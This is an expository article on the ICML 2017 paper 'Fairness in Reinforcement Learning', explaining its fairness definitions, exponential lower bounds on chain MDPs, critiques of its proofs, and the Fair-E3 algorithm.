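# "Fairness in Reinforcement Learning" by Jabbari, Joseph, Kearns, Morgenstern and Roth (ICML 2017)

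## The fairness rule and where it came from

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is a paper in theoretical computer science by Shahin Jabbari, Matthew Joseph, Michael Kearns, Jamie Morgenstern and Aaron Roth, who were then all at the University of Pennsylvania. It studies algorithms that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, in settings where those actions affect people, such as hiring, college admissions and lending. The authors propose that such an algorithm should never favour one action over another that has better long-run consequences, and they work out how much this slows learning. The rule applies from the first decision, when the algorithm has almost no data.

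Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues posted a first version, *Fair Learning in Markovian Environments*, on the preprint server arXiv in November 2016. That month, Morgenstern presented the group's preceding paper, on a simpler learning problem, at FATML, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The group renamed the arXiv paper *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Sydney in August 2017.

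### States, rewards and long-term value

The ICML version introduces its model with the example of a firm that hires repeatedly. The firm can hire from the part of the applicant pool it understands well, which favors short-term productivity, or it can hire people from less familiar backgrounds, which lowers productivity at first but may strengthen the applicant pool later.

"Fairness in Reinforcement Learning" models such situations as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An MDP has n states and k actions. In each round, the algorithm is in some state s, picks an action a, collects a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. At the start, it doesn't know these probabilities or the average rewards. For the firm, an action is a choice of which applicants to target and hire, the reward is the short-term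 effect on productivity, and the state is the make-up of the workforce and the applicant pool. A policy assigns to every state an action or a probability distribution over actions.

Rewards in the near future count for more than distant ones. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of a reward once for every step that it lies ahead. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now, and 1/(1−γ), here 10, indicates roughly how many steps ahead matter. The long-term value Q*(s,a) is then the expected discounted sum of rewards for someone who takes action a in state s and acts optimally ever after:

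Q*(s,a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Q* can rank choices differently from immediate reward, as an example with invented figures for the firm shows. Hiring from the familiar pool yields 0.6 a round and changes nothing. Hiring from the broader pool yields 0.4 in the first round, because the newcomers need training, but it improves the stock of applicants enough to yield 0.8 in every later round. With γ = 0.9, the broader pool is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.6. The familiar pool is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 7.44, since acting optimally afterwards means switching to the broader pool one round later. The broader pool therefore has the higher Q* value despite its lower immediate reward.

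### The bandit rule of 2016

Four of the five authors had already stated the fairness rule for an easier setting, bandit problems, in *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016). In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options, called "arms", whose rewards are unknown, and its choices don't affect the situations it faces later. The paper's running example is a lender who sees one applicant from each of k populations every day and grants one loan.

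Each applicant j has a file of information x_j, and an unknown function f_j maps the file to an expected payoff. The function may differ between populations because the same credential can carry different information. For instance, a high SAT score may deserve less weight in a wealthy population that employs tutors than in a working-class one that does not. By the authors' definition, an algorithm is fair if, with probability at least 1−δ, in every round it chooses applicant j with higher probability than applicant j′ only if f_j(x_j) > f_j′(x_j′).

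The rule compares individuals rather than population averages. If one population is less creditworthy on average, the lender may give its members fewer loans without breaking the rule. But on a day when that population's applicant is at least as good as the other population's, the lender may not favour the other applicant. The idea comes from a 2012 proposal by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. Their version needs someone to supply a measure of similarity. Joseph and colleagues use expected reward as the measure, so the rule no longer conflicts with the lender's own interest. A lender who knew every f_j could satisfy the rule by picking the best applicant and breaking ties at random.

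The lender does not know the f_j, so a fair algorithm has to treat two arms alike until the data show which is better. It keeps a confidence interval around its estimate for each arm and gives equal probability to any two arms whose intervals overlap. Overlaps also chain together, so if A's interval overlaps B's and B's overlaps C's, all three arms must get the same probability, even when A is plainly better than C and an ordinary algorithm would have dropped C long before.

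The delay can be quantified using regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always choosing the best arm. *Fairness in Learning*, the slides for the FATML talk (Morgenstern, Joseph and colleagues, 2016), summarises the result for k arms with no information about individuals. Ordinary algorithms achieve regret of order √(kT), while fair ones can do no better than order √(k³T). The average loss per round therefore becomes small after roughly k rounds for ordinary algorithms and k³ for fair ones. With ten arms, that means ten rounds and a thousand rounds respectively, up to constants.

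When applicants do come with files, how long fair learning takes depends on what kind of function the f_j are. Joseph and colleagues related it to KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"), an existing model in which a learner must either predict accurately or announce that it does not know. They showed how to turn any KWIK learner into a fair bandit algorithm, and vice versa. If payoffs are a linear function of d features, fair learning takes time polynomial in d. If they instead follow a conjunction (for example, an applicant repays if he or she has a degree, a clean driving history and no previous default), any fair algorithm needs a number of rounds exponential in d, although the same problem is easy without the fairness rule. The group proved this exponential lower bound before it turned to MDPs.

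### From immediate to long-term reward

Applied unchanged to an MDP, the bandit rule would rank actions by their immediate reward. In the hiring example above, the familiar pool would rank first, 0.6 against 0.4, and the firm would have to choose it with probability at least one half in every round, although the best policy never chooses it. An omniscient bandit learner could follow the rule without losing any reward, but in an MDP the same rule would forbid optimal behaviour in the cases where looking ahead matters most. "Fairness in Reinforcement Learning" therefore replaces immediate reward with Q*.

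The paper's first version illustrated this with college admissions, where the reward is the graduation rate of the admitted class and the state includes the high-school graduation rates of different populations, which the college's decisions affect over time. Admitting students with less preparation may lower the reward now but raise it later by improving the whole applicant pool. Jabbari and colleagues wrote that a rule that judges actions by long-term reward would permit such "affirmative action" for a time, provided the later gains outweigh the early loss.

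"Permit" is too weak a word for what the rule does here. The college breaks the rule if it favours better prepared students when admitting the less prepared ones has the higher Q*, and also if it favours the less prepared when admitting them has even a slightly lower Q*. This argument for affirmative action is entirely instrumental and depends entirely on what the designer has counted as reward. A benefit to applicants that doesn't affect the college's graduation rate has no weight.

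According to the ICML text of *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a hiring process that obeys the rule likewise cannot target one population over another if hiring from either would bring the firm similar long-term benefit. The exact rule requires equal probabilities only when the benefits are exactly equal, so a firm that knew of a tiny difference could hire only from the population that offered more benefit. During learning, however, "similar" is accurate because a learner cannot tell a tiny difference from none.

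### How Rawlsian is the rule?

The rule is reputed to come from the political philosopher John Rawls, which is partly true. The reputation rests on a sister paper from October 2016, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, which was first titled "Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning". That first version modelled the bandit rule on Rawls's "fair equality of opportunity", the principle that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, whatever position they were born into. Expected reward stands in for talent, and the chance of selection for prospects. The first version also cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against employment tests that kept out Black applicants and had not been shown to relate to the job. "Fairness in Reinforcement Learning" makes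 no such argument. The paper's first version lists the sister paper in its references under the Rawlsian title, and the final text does not mention Rawls.

There is good reason to doubt the label even for the bandit rule. In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) distinguish formal equality of opportunity, under which the most qualified candidate wins and irrelevant traits do not count, from Rawls's version, which concerns the chance to become qualified. In an example they take from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a society lets any child compete to be a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The contests are formally fair but fail Rawls's test. Winning also brings further training and experience, so an early advantage grows from one formally fair contest to the next.

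By this division, the Penn rule is formal. It uses an applicant's expected payoff at the time of the decision, regardless of how the applicant came by it. The separate functions f_j for different populations serve to measure present quality accurately, not to compensate for disadvantage, and Arif Khan and colleagues count accurate measurement across groups as a requirement of formal equality.

The best reply concedes the classification and argues that the rule suits the setting where it is applied. By the time a hiring algorithm sees an applicant, it is too late to supply the schooling that Rawls had in mind, and Arif Khan and colleagues themselves stress that employers need people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. The reinforcement learning version has the further advantage that Q* includes the effect of today's choices on tomorrow's applicants,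 so an action can have a higher value because it builds up qualifications, but only to the extent that the decision-maker profits. If a lender's harsh terms ruin a borrower's credit record, Q* includes the lender's lost business but not the borrower's loss.

The objection to the label therefore succeeds, but it is weaker against the rule itself, because Joseph and colleagues claim only a minimal guarantee for it in the later text of the sister paper. They write that the rule does not promise to correct for past inequities or biased data, and they call it "weakly meritocratic", which is a better name. A closer reading of Rawls would not settle the matter of affirmative action either, because he gave no opinion on whether his principle calls for preferential treatment, as one correspondent points out in the Blog of the APA's *John Rawls and Fair Equality of Opportunity* (2022).

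### The three definitions

In an MDP, a learning algorithm L looks at the current state s and the history h of everything that has happened so far (states, actions, rewards) and produces a probability for each action. Write L(s,a,h) for the probability of action a. The paper has one exact definition of fairness and two relaxations, each with a tolerance α:

- Exact fairness: if Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a′), then L(s,a,h) ≥ L(s,a′,h).
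- Approximate-choice fairness: if Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a′), then L(s,a,h) ≥ L(s,a′,h) − α.
- Approximate-action fairness: if Q*(s,a) > Q*(s,a′) + α, then L(s,a,h) ≥ L(s,a′,h).

Each condition must hold for all states, all pairs of actions and all rounds, with probability at least 1−δ. The definitions allow a small failure probability δ because a run of unrepresentative data can mislead any learner. In approximate-choice fairness, α is the most by which the probability of choosing a worse action may exceed the probability of choosing a better one. In approximate-action fairness, α is an amount of long-term reward, and the algorithm may favour a worse action by any margin in probability if that action's long-term reward is within α of the better one's.

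In this example, a single state has three actions with Q* values of 10, 10 and 9.5. The table shows whether the fairness rule allows each of six ways of choosing among them.

| Probabilities | Exact | Choice, α = 0.1 | Action, α = 0.1 | Action, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | fair | fair | fair | fair |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | fair | fair | fair | fair |
| (1, 0, 0) | unfair | unfair | fair | fair |
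| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | unfair | fair | fair | fair |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | unfair | fair | unfair | fair |
| (0, 0, 1) | unfair | unfair | unfair | fair |

The probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) break exact fairness because the first two actions are equally good but one is more likely to be chosen. Approximate-choice fairness allows this because the difference in probability is 0.1, exactly the amount it tolerates. Approximate-action fairness also allows it, at any α above 0, because it places no constraint on tied actions. The two relaxations differ on (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), where the extra probability goes to the worst action. The difference in probability is still 0.1, but the third action is worse by 0.5, so approximate-action fairness rules these probabilities out for every α below 0.5. At an α of 0.6, the third action no longer counts as worse, and the algorithm may choose it every time.

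That last verdict matters because gaps in Q* can be small even between actions that lead to very different futures. In the hiring figures the gap was 7.6 − 7.44 = 0.16. Q* assumes optimal behaviour from the next round on, so the gap reflects only one round's delay from choosing the familiar pool. Under approximate-action fairness with α = 0.2, a firm could hire from the familiar pool in every round without breaking the rule, even though it would earn a discounted total of 6 where 7.6 was available.

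Much of the later mathematics relies on two facts about the definitions. First, a policy that chooses uniformly at random among the actions with the highest Q* in each state is both optimal and exactly fair. In the example, this policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0). An optimal policy that breaks ties in a fixed way, like (1, 0, 0), fails the exact rule but satisfies approximate-action fairness at every α. Second, choosing uniformly at random among all actions is fair under every definition, whatever the Q* values are, because it favours no action over another. An algorithm can therefore always fall back on this policy, but doing so ignores whatever it has learned.

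### Why every decision counts, and what the rule still allows

Jabbari and colleagues apply their fairness rule throughout learning, rather than adopting a more lenient rule that checks only the final policy. Decisions made during learning affect real applicants, and the learning period may be long or may never end. Many efficient learning algorithms follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means favoring options about which little is known, in case they turn out well. Jabbari and colleagues write that fairness generally requires "uniformity in the face of uncertainty" instead. Following their exact rule throughout makes the time needed to learn grow exponentially with the number of states.

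The sister paper contains the fullest defence of that decision. An efficient bandit algorithm treats people unfairly in an ever smaller share of rounds, but the number of people it has wronged can still become large. If the chance of wronging someone in round t falls as 1/√t, for example, about 2,000 people will be wronged over a million rounds. Joseph and colleagues also note that nobody has shown how to allow a small fraction of unfair rounds without opening the way to discrimination against a correspondingly small population. If one per cent of rounds were allowed to be unfair, all of the unfair treatment could fall on a group that makes up one per cent of applicants.

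The rule is strict about timing, but it only forbids favouring the worse option and doesn't require the algorithm to favour the better one. The authors admit that this leaves room for what they call "conditional discrimination". Suppose a firm chooses between one candidate from group A and one from group B in each round. It hires A's candidate when that candidate is better, but tosses a coin when B's is better. Every decision satisfies exact fairness, but if each group has the better candidate half of the time, A gets three quarters of the jobs. The rule allows this pattern because it compares only the actions available at one moment, not the treatment of A in one round with the treatment of B in another.

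The rule's leniency makes the paper's impossibility proofs stronger, because whatever slows down an algorithm under this rule also slows it down under any stricter one. But the leniency doesn't help an applicant from group B. The firm loses reward whenever the coin picks the weaker candidate, so an algorithm designed to increase reward will tend to stop using the coin, but the fairness rule doesn't require it to stop.

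## Why obeying the rule slows learning exponentially

Even a rule this lenient can slow learning exponentially. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a chain of n states, s₁ to sₙ, and two actions, R and L. The learner starts in s₁. R moves it one state along the chain, or keeps it in place if it is already in sₙ, and L returns it to s₁ from any state. Every state before sₙ gives a reward of 0.5 per round. The reward in sₙ is 0.5 in the "flat" version of the chain and 1 in the "prize" version. Nothing in the chain is random, but the learner isn't told which version it is in.

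In the hiring example, R would be a round of hiring from the broader pool and L a round of hiring from the familiar one. Enough consecutive rounds of R may or may not transform the applicant pool, and a single round of L undoes all the progress.

In the prize version, R has the higher Q* in every state, and the best policy is to walk to the end and stay there. In the flat version, every policy earns 0.5 per round, so L and R have the same Q* everywhere.

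The paper counts a learner as having learned once it is ε-optimal. Let V*(s) be the expected discounted reward from starting in state s and acting optimally. A learner is ε-optimal after T rounds if, from then on, the average V* of the states it has visited is at most 2ε/(1−γ) below the long-run average V* of the states the optimal policy visits. No state can have a value above 1/(1−γ), so at ε = 1/8 the learner may fall short by a quarter of the maximum possible value.

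### The proof for exact fairness

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* proves (Theorem 3) that if δ < 1/4, γ > 1/2 and ε < 1/8, no exactly fair algorithm can be ε-optimal within O(kⁿ) rounds, where k is the number of actions and n is the number of states.

1. Run the same algorithm on both versions of the chain with the same random numbers. Until it enters sₙ it collects 0.5 in every round of either version, so it makes the same choices in both.
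2. In the flat version L and R tie in every state. Exact fairness then requires each to be at least as likely as the other, so both have probability 1/2 in every round.
3. The algorithm must therefore also choose evenly in the prize version until it reaches the end, although always choosing R would be perfectly fair there.
4. Any L sends it back to s₁, so it reaches the end only after n−1 R's in a row.

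Let E(m) be the average number of rounds the learner needs to get m R's in a row. After m−1 in a row, the next round completes the run with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends the learner back to the start, so E(m) = E(m−1) + 1 + ½E(m). This simplifies to E(m) = 2E(m−1) + 2. Since E(0) = 0, the solution is E(m) = 2^(m+1) − 2. With n states the learner needs n−1 R's in a row, which takes 2ⁿ − 2 rounds on average. That is 1,022 rounds for 10 states, about 1.05 million for 20 and about 1.07 billion for 30. A learner that always chose R would need 9, 19 and 29 rounds.

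The learner is unlikely to reach the end quickly by luck. A run starting in any given round succeeds with probability 1/2^(n−1), and there are at most T starting rounds, so the chance of reaching the end within T rounds is at most T/2^(n−1). For 30 states and a million rounds, this is below 0.2 per cent.

Until it reaches the end, the learner spends most of its time near the start. With 30 states and γ = 0.9, the states it visits in the prize version have an average V* of about 5.3, compared with 10 for the last state. This gap is too large for ε-optimality, which allows a shortfall of only 2.5 at ε = 1/8. Even if the learner used the failure probability δ to choose R every time in a quarter of its runs, the average would rise to about 6.4 at best, which is still too low.

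The printed proof is less direct and applies only to very long chains. It considers 2^(n−2f) rounds, where f is 1/(1−γ^(1/3)) rounded up, and assumes that n is at least 100f². For γ = 0.9, this means f = 29 and a chain of at least 84,100 states. The calculation above doesn't need this restriction, which comes from how the proof bounds the values along the chain.

Adding actions makes the wait longer. If k−1 actions lead back to the start and only one leads onward, a fair learner picks the onward action with probability 1/k each time, and the average wait becomes (kⁿ − k)/(k−1) rounds. With three actions and 20 states, that is about 1.7 billion rounds.

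### Tolerating small differences in probability

Approximate-choice fairness, which lets the probability of a worse action exceed that of a better one by up to α, doesn't remove the problem. In the flat version, the probabilities of R and L may differ by α, so with two actions R can have probability at most (1+α)/2, which is 0.55 for α = 0.1. If R has probability p, getting m R's in a row takes (p^(−m) − 1)/(1−p) rounds on average. The table shows the average number of rounds to reach the end of the chain.

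| States | Always R | Exact fairness | Choice, α = 0.1 | Choice, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,022 | 480 | 49 |
| 20 | 19 | 1.05 million | 190,000 | 940 |
| 30 | 29 | 1.07 billion | 75 million | 16,800 |

Theorem 4 states the general result that, for α < 1/4 and under the other conditions of Theorem 3, no approximate-choice fair algorithm can be ε-optimal in a number of rounds of order (k/(1+kα))ⁿ. Its proof uses a limit of 1/2 + α, which is looser than the definition's (1+α)/2. For 20 states and α = 0.1, the looser limit gives about 41,000 rounds instead of 190,000, but growth is exponential under both. Even at α = 0.5, which is outside the theorem's range and lets the learner choose R three times as often as L, every ten additional states multiply the number of rounds by about 18.

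### Learning without the rule

The wait would be long even without random choices. A learner that alternated between its two actions in each state, starting with L, would visit each state half as often as the one before it, and would need 2^(n−1) visits to the start before it reached the end. An efficient learner has to use what it has learned about the early states to get past them. E³, the algorithm of Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, does this by planning a route through known states to an unknown one. On the chain, it chooses R in every known state until it reaches an unknown one. Exact fairness forbids favoring R in this way, because L might be just as good.

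Researchers met similar difficulties long before fairness was raised. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) report earlier findings that learning from scratch takes exponential time in many goal-reaching problems unless the algorithm is augmented. They show that a simple change to the task's representation or the algorithm's initial values makes learning tractable. A fair learner can't use initial values to steer its exploration this way, because they would make it favour some actions before it had any data about them.

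According to the list *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* on hunch.net, Kearns and Singh obtained the first polynomial result for MDPs with random transitions, followed by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, whose algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to the rewards it has observed. Later research concerned the exact size of the polynomial. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses a remaining gap between the best algorithms and the theoretical limit when data are scarce.

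The rule slows learning far less in the simplest bandit problems of Joseph and colleagues, because a learner that chooses among k arms with equal probability still tries each one about once every k rounds. On the chain, the only informative reward comes after n−1 correct choices in a row, and a learner choosing this way almost never gets that far.

### How much depends on the chain

The theorems concern the worst case, and the chain is extreme because a single L erases all progress. Suppose L moved the learner back by only one state. L and R would still tie everywhere in the flat version, so an exactly fair learner would still have to choose between them with equal probability until it reached the end. But it would then follow an ordinary random walk, which takes n(n−1) rounds on average to reach the end. For 30 states, that is 870 rounds instead of 1.07 billion. A firm that returns to its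 old hiring practice for one round probably loses some, but not all, of its progress, so the milder chain is arguably the better model of hiring.

The performance target also matters. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* notes that ε-optimality is stricter than Kearns and Singh's earlier target, which lets an algorithm stop in any state from which it can earn a nearly optimal discounted reward. With 30 states and γ = 0.9, the start of the prize version is worth 5.24, and a learner that never leaves it earns 5. Under the older target, the learner could stop there at once and be less than 5 per cent short. The paper uses the stricter target because an algorithm should not settle in a poor state if the optimal policy would eventually leave it for a better one. This is reasonable, but it means that the exponential dependence on n comes partly from counting a distant prize whose discounted value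 at the start is small.

Some evidence from practice also suggests that such worst cases are not typical. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) observes that random exploration takes exponential time in the worst case in theory, yet reinforcement learning with neural networks often relies on it. This offers limited reassurance about fair learning, because practical systems usually take the action that looks best so far and only occasionally try a random one, whereas an exactly fair learner has to keep choosing evenly until it is confident that one action is better.

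### Theorem 5: tolerating small differences in value

Approximate-action fairness forbids favouring an action only if its Q* is lower by more than α, and distant prizes make little difference to Q*. At the start of the prize version, R is better than L by 0.5γ^(n−1). With 30 states and γ = 0.9 this is about 0.02, so at α = 0.1 the rule lets the learner favour either action. Only a shorter chain, or a γ closer to 1, can produce a gap above α. The longest chain that does so has roughly ln(1/(2α))/(1−γ) states, so how much approximate-action fairness slows learning depends on 1/(1−γ) instead of n.

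Theorem 5 shows that no approximate-action fair algorithm can be ε-optimal in on the order of k^(c/(1−γ)) rounds, where c is any number between 1/2 and 1. The theorem holds when δ < 1/4, α < 1/8, γ exceeds both 0.9 and c, and ε < (1 − e^(c−1))/16. The upper limit on ε approaches zero as c approaches 1, and at c = 0.9 it is already about 0.006.

The paper's first version had a weaker bound, k^(1/√(1−γ)). For two actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1,024 rounds, while the newer one, at c = 0.9, is about 10²⁷. The construction hardly changed between versions. Jabbari and colleagues had already considered 2^(n/2) rounds on a chain whose length grew in proportion to 1/(1−γ) in the first version, so their argument, if sound, supported a stronger bound than the one they stated.

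However, the proof has the same gap in both versions. This is an independent check, not a published correction, so anyone who wants to use it should re-derive it first. The proof uses the chain from Theorem 3 and concludes that a fair algorithm must choose R and L with equal probability because R is better than L by more than α in the prize version. But that premise only requires the algorithm to choose R at least as often as L. In the flat version all actions tie, and approximate-action fairness places no constraint on ties. An algorithm that always chooses R therefore satisfies the fairness constraint in both the prize and flat versions, and it reaches the end in n−1 rounds.

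A fair algorithm must be fair in every MDP, including those in which R leads somewhere terrible, so it can't choose R blindly. This doesn't repair the proof, because a cautious learner can verify one state at a time that choosing R is fair. Suppose it has found that R leads from each state up to sᵢ to the next one, and that every state up to and including sᵢ₊₁ pays 0.5 and leads back to the start under L. Moving from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ then loses no reward, because the learner can still earn 0.5 per round from there by choosing L. If anything better exists, it is further along the chain, and nearer to sᵢ₊₁ than to the start. R is therefore at least as good as L in sᵢ, whatever the rest of the chain looks like, and the learner may choose it every time.

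In states it has not yet certified, the learner chooses evenly between L and R, which is always fair. Each new state takes a few trips along the part of the chain already certified, so the total number of steps grows roughly as n², multiplied by the number of repetitions the learner needs to be confident that the outcomes are not due to chance. Under exact fairness, knowing that R is at least as good as L does not help, because the two could still be tied, and in a tie the learner must choose evenly.

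Changing the rewards fixes the argument. State s₁ gives a small reward r, chosen so that γr > α. The middle states give no reward, and the last state gives a reward of either 0 or 1. The actions are unchanged.

If the last state's reward is 0, the best policy is to stay at the start. Choosing R delays the reward from s₁ by one round, so L is better by γr in every state, and a fair algorithm may not favour R. If the last state's reward is 1, the best policy is to walk to the end, provided that the chain isn't too long. R is then better than L by γ^(n−1) − γr in s₁ and by more in every later state. If this gap also exceeds α, a fair algorithm may not favour L. Since the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases until it reaches the last state, it must choose L and R with equal probability until then. Certifying R state by state no longer works, because each step away from the start now sacrifices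 reward that only a reward of 1 in the last state could make up for.

For example, with γ = 0.95, α = 0.1, r = 0.12 and n = 30, L is better by 0.114 in the first case and R is better by at least 0.112 in the second, so both gaps exceed α. The learner needs about 1.07 billion rounds on average to reach the last state. If there is a prize, the states it visits before then have an average V* of about 4.8, which is about 15.2 below the last state's V* of 20. ε-optimality at ε = 1/8 allows a shortfall of at most 5.

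The original chain and the repaired one share a smaller defect. The paper assumes throughout that every policy's long-run behaviour is independent of its starting state, but a policy that chooses L in s₁ and R in sₙ stays in whichever of those two states it starts in. Giving every action a small chance, say one in ten thousand, of sending the learner back to s₁ fixes this and keeps both gaps in the example larger than 0.1.

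The repaired chain can be about as long as the one in the printed proof, so the average wait still grows exponentially in 1/(1−γ). The upper bound proved for the paper's own algorithm, Fair-E3, is also exponential in 1/(1−γ). With α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and r = 0.1015, the chain can have 160 states, and the average wait is then about 10⁴⁸ rounds.

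## The Fair-E3 algorithm, step by step

Approximate-action fairness makes learning time exponential in 1/(1−γ), but not necessarily in the number of states. Fair-E3, the algorithm by Jabbari and colleagues, satisfies this looser rule and, for a fixed γ, learns in time polynomial in the number of states. It adapts E3 by replacing the parts that break the rule.

### E3 and where it is unfair

E3 is short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describe three kinds of behaviour:

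- In an unknown state, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there and records the reward and the next state.
- After enough visits, its estimates of the state's average reward and transition probabilities are accurate, and the state becomes known. If this takes m visits, at least one of n states is known after n(m−1)+1 such steps.
- In a known state, E3 makes two plans on a model of the known states, in which a single dead end without reward stands for everything unknown. One plan earns as much as possible inside the known states and the other has the best chance of reaching the dead end. E3 follows the first if it is nearly optimal for the whole MDP, and otherwise the second.

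Kearns and Singh proved that one of the two plans always works. Every successful escape adds data about an unknown state, so escapes can't go on forever.

Taking the least-tried action breaks the fairness rule because that action gets probability 1, however bad it is. A firm that had hired from the familiar pool five times and from the broader pool four times would be certain to choose the broader pool next. The escape plan also breaks the rule because it ignores reward, so it takes a terrible action over a good one if the terrible one leads to an unknown state sooner.

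Algorithms newer than E3 learn faster but are harder to make fair. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) present one of these, R-MAX, as simpler and more general than E3. The learner assumes that every unfamiliar action gives the maximum reward and always follows the policy that would be best if this were true. Either the policy does well or it leads the learner to try unfamiliar actions and learn more, so R-MAX needs no separate exploration plan.

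Inflating the values of unfamiliar actions makes fairness difficult. In a discounted version with γ = 0.9, the learner would value an unfamiliar action at 10 and prefer it to a familiar one worth 9, even if the unfamiliar action was really worth 2. Deleting the actions with low values wouldn't help, because the inflated values would cause the better action to be deleted. With realistic values, the learner would lose its reason to explore. E3 keeps exploration in separate steps, which the designer can change one at a time.

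### Random trajectories and known states

In an unknown state, Fair-E3 chooses uniformly among all k actions and continues to do so for H rounds, whatever states it passes through. This is fair under every definition in the paper. H is the horizon, the number of rounds after which all later rewards together add at most ε to the discounted total:

H = ln(ε(1−γ)) / ln γ

The random trajectories also provide the data for a stricter test than E3's of when a state is known. E3 only has to estimate what happens one step after each action, but Fair-E3 has to estimate Q*, which depends on everything that could follow, including what happens in states that are still unknown. A trajectory that continues through those states gives some evidence about them before they become known.

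The method comes from *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999), which studied planning with a simulator when the learner may see the state only partially. A random trajectory is evidence about every policy that would have made the same choices, so the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. Testing each policy separately would need new data for each one. An MDP with n states and k actions has kⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, and the logarithm of kⁿ is n ln k.

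Exploration time grows exponentially with the horizon H, because a random trajectory matches a given policy in all H rounds with probability 1/k^H, where k is the number of actions. With two actions and ten rounds, that probability is one in 1,024.

A state becomes known after k × max{m₁, m₂} trajectories from it. Up to constant factors, the two requirements are:

- m₁ = k^(H+3) · n · (1/((1−γ)α))² · ln(k/δ), for the estimates of Q*
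- m₂ = (n/min{ε, α})⁴ · H⁸ · ln(1/δ), for the estimates of rewards and transitions

### Removing the poor actions

Once a state is known, Fair-E3 deletes every action whose Q* is more than α below that of the best action, which produces the α-restricted MDP. Any policy in this MDP satisfies approximate-action fairness, because an action that is worse than another by more than α is also worse than the best by more than α, so it has probability zero. The best actions are always kept, so the restriction does not lower the best achievable reward. It is stricter than the fairness rule, which would also allow choosing uniformly among all the actions.

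The printed proof allows each of the algorithm's estimates an error of α/2, which is too much when the cut-off is α. Suppose α is 0.1, the best action is worth 10 but estimated at 9.95, and another is worth 9.81 but estimated at 9.86. The estimated gap is 0.09, so the second action survives although it is 0.19 worse. Estimating Q* to within α/4 and cutting at α/2 solves the problem and changes the learning time only by a constant factor.

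### Two models for planning

Like E3, Fair-E3 plans with two models of the known states. Both preserve the transitions between known states and replace all unknown states with one absorbing state, s₀. In the exploitation MDP, known states keep their average rewards and s₀ has reward 0. In the exploration MDP, known states have reward 0 and s₀ gives a reward of 1 per round. Fair-E3 applies the same restriction to both MDPs, so even its plan for reaching unknown states uses only actions within α of the best.

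The restriction has to use Q* in the true MDP. The paper defines it this way, but its notation for the restricted models could suggest that each uses its own Q*, which would be unfair in both cases. Suppose a known state gives a reward of 0.5 per round and has two actions, Stay and Go, where Go leads to an unknown state. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1.

| | Stay | Go | Action deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
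| True Q* if the unknown state is worth 9 | 8.24 | 8.6 | Stay |
| True Q* if the unknown state is worth 2 | 5 | 2.3 | Go |
| Q* in the exploitation MDP | 5 | 0.5 | Go |
| Q* in the exploration MDP | 8.1 | 9 | Stay |

If Fair-E3 deleted actions from each MDP using that MDP's own Q*, it would always delete Go from the exploitation MDP, even when Go is the better action, and Stay from the exploration MDP. It can use the true Q* instead because its random trajectories have already passed through the unknown state.

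### Why a fair escape route exists

Jabbari and colleagues use a fair version of Kearns and Singh's lemma to show that the restriction does not leave Fair-E3 stuck with a poor policy and no fair way to find a better one. That could happen if every route out of the known states used a deleted action.

Suppose an optimal policy π* starts in a known state. For each of the first T states it visits, we add up the discounted rewards of the following T rounds. The sum of these T totals is π*'s score, which depends on at most 2T rounds.

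1. π* only uses actions with the highest Q*, and the restriction never deletes those. Fair-E3 may therefore follow π* in every known state.
2. If π* stays in known states for all 2T rounds, it collects the same rewards in the exploitation MDP as in the true one.
3. The two scores can therefore differ only in runs that leave the known states. Each of the T totals is at most T, so such a run changes the score by at most T². If π* leaves with probability p, its average scores differ by at most pT².
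4. Suppose that no policy in the restricted exploitation MDP comes within βT of π*'s true score, where β is the tolerated shortfall per visited state. Then π* doesn't come that close there either, so pT² > βT and p > β/T.

When good exploitation is impossible, following π* is fair and escapes with probability above β/T. The algorithm doesn't know π*, but it can search the restricted exploration MDP for the policy most likely to escape, which does at least as well.

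The printed lemma is stronger than this. It compares the exploitation policy with the best of all policies over T rounds, which may give up more than α of discounted reward to reach a distant reward. The restriction rules out such policies, so the comparison can fail even when every state is known. ε-optimality only requires the comparison with π*.

The exploitation policy should also maximise the score used in the proof, rather than just the discounted reward from the current state. Otherwise, a small estimation error could keep the algorithm at the start of a long chain with a reward at the end.

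### The complete algorithm

T* is the mixing time of the optimal policy. This is the number of rounds after which the probability of being in each state is close to its long-run value, regardless of the starting state.

1. In an unknown state, follow a random trajectory for H rounds.
2. In a known state, build the two restricted models and find the best policy in each.
3. Simulate the exploration policy for 2T* rounds many times and count how often it reaches s₀.
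4. If it does so often enough, follow it for up to 2T* rounds. Otherwise, follow the exploitation policy for T* rounds.
5. On reaching an unknown state at any point, drop the current policy and return to step 1.

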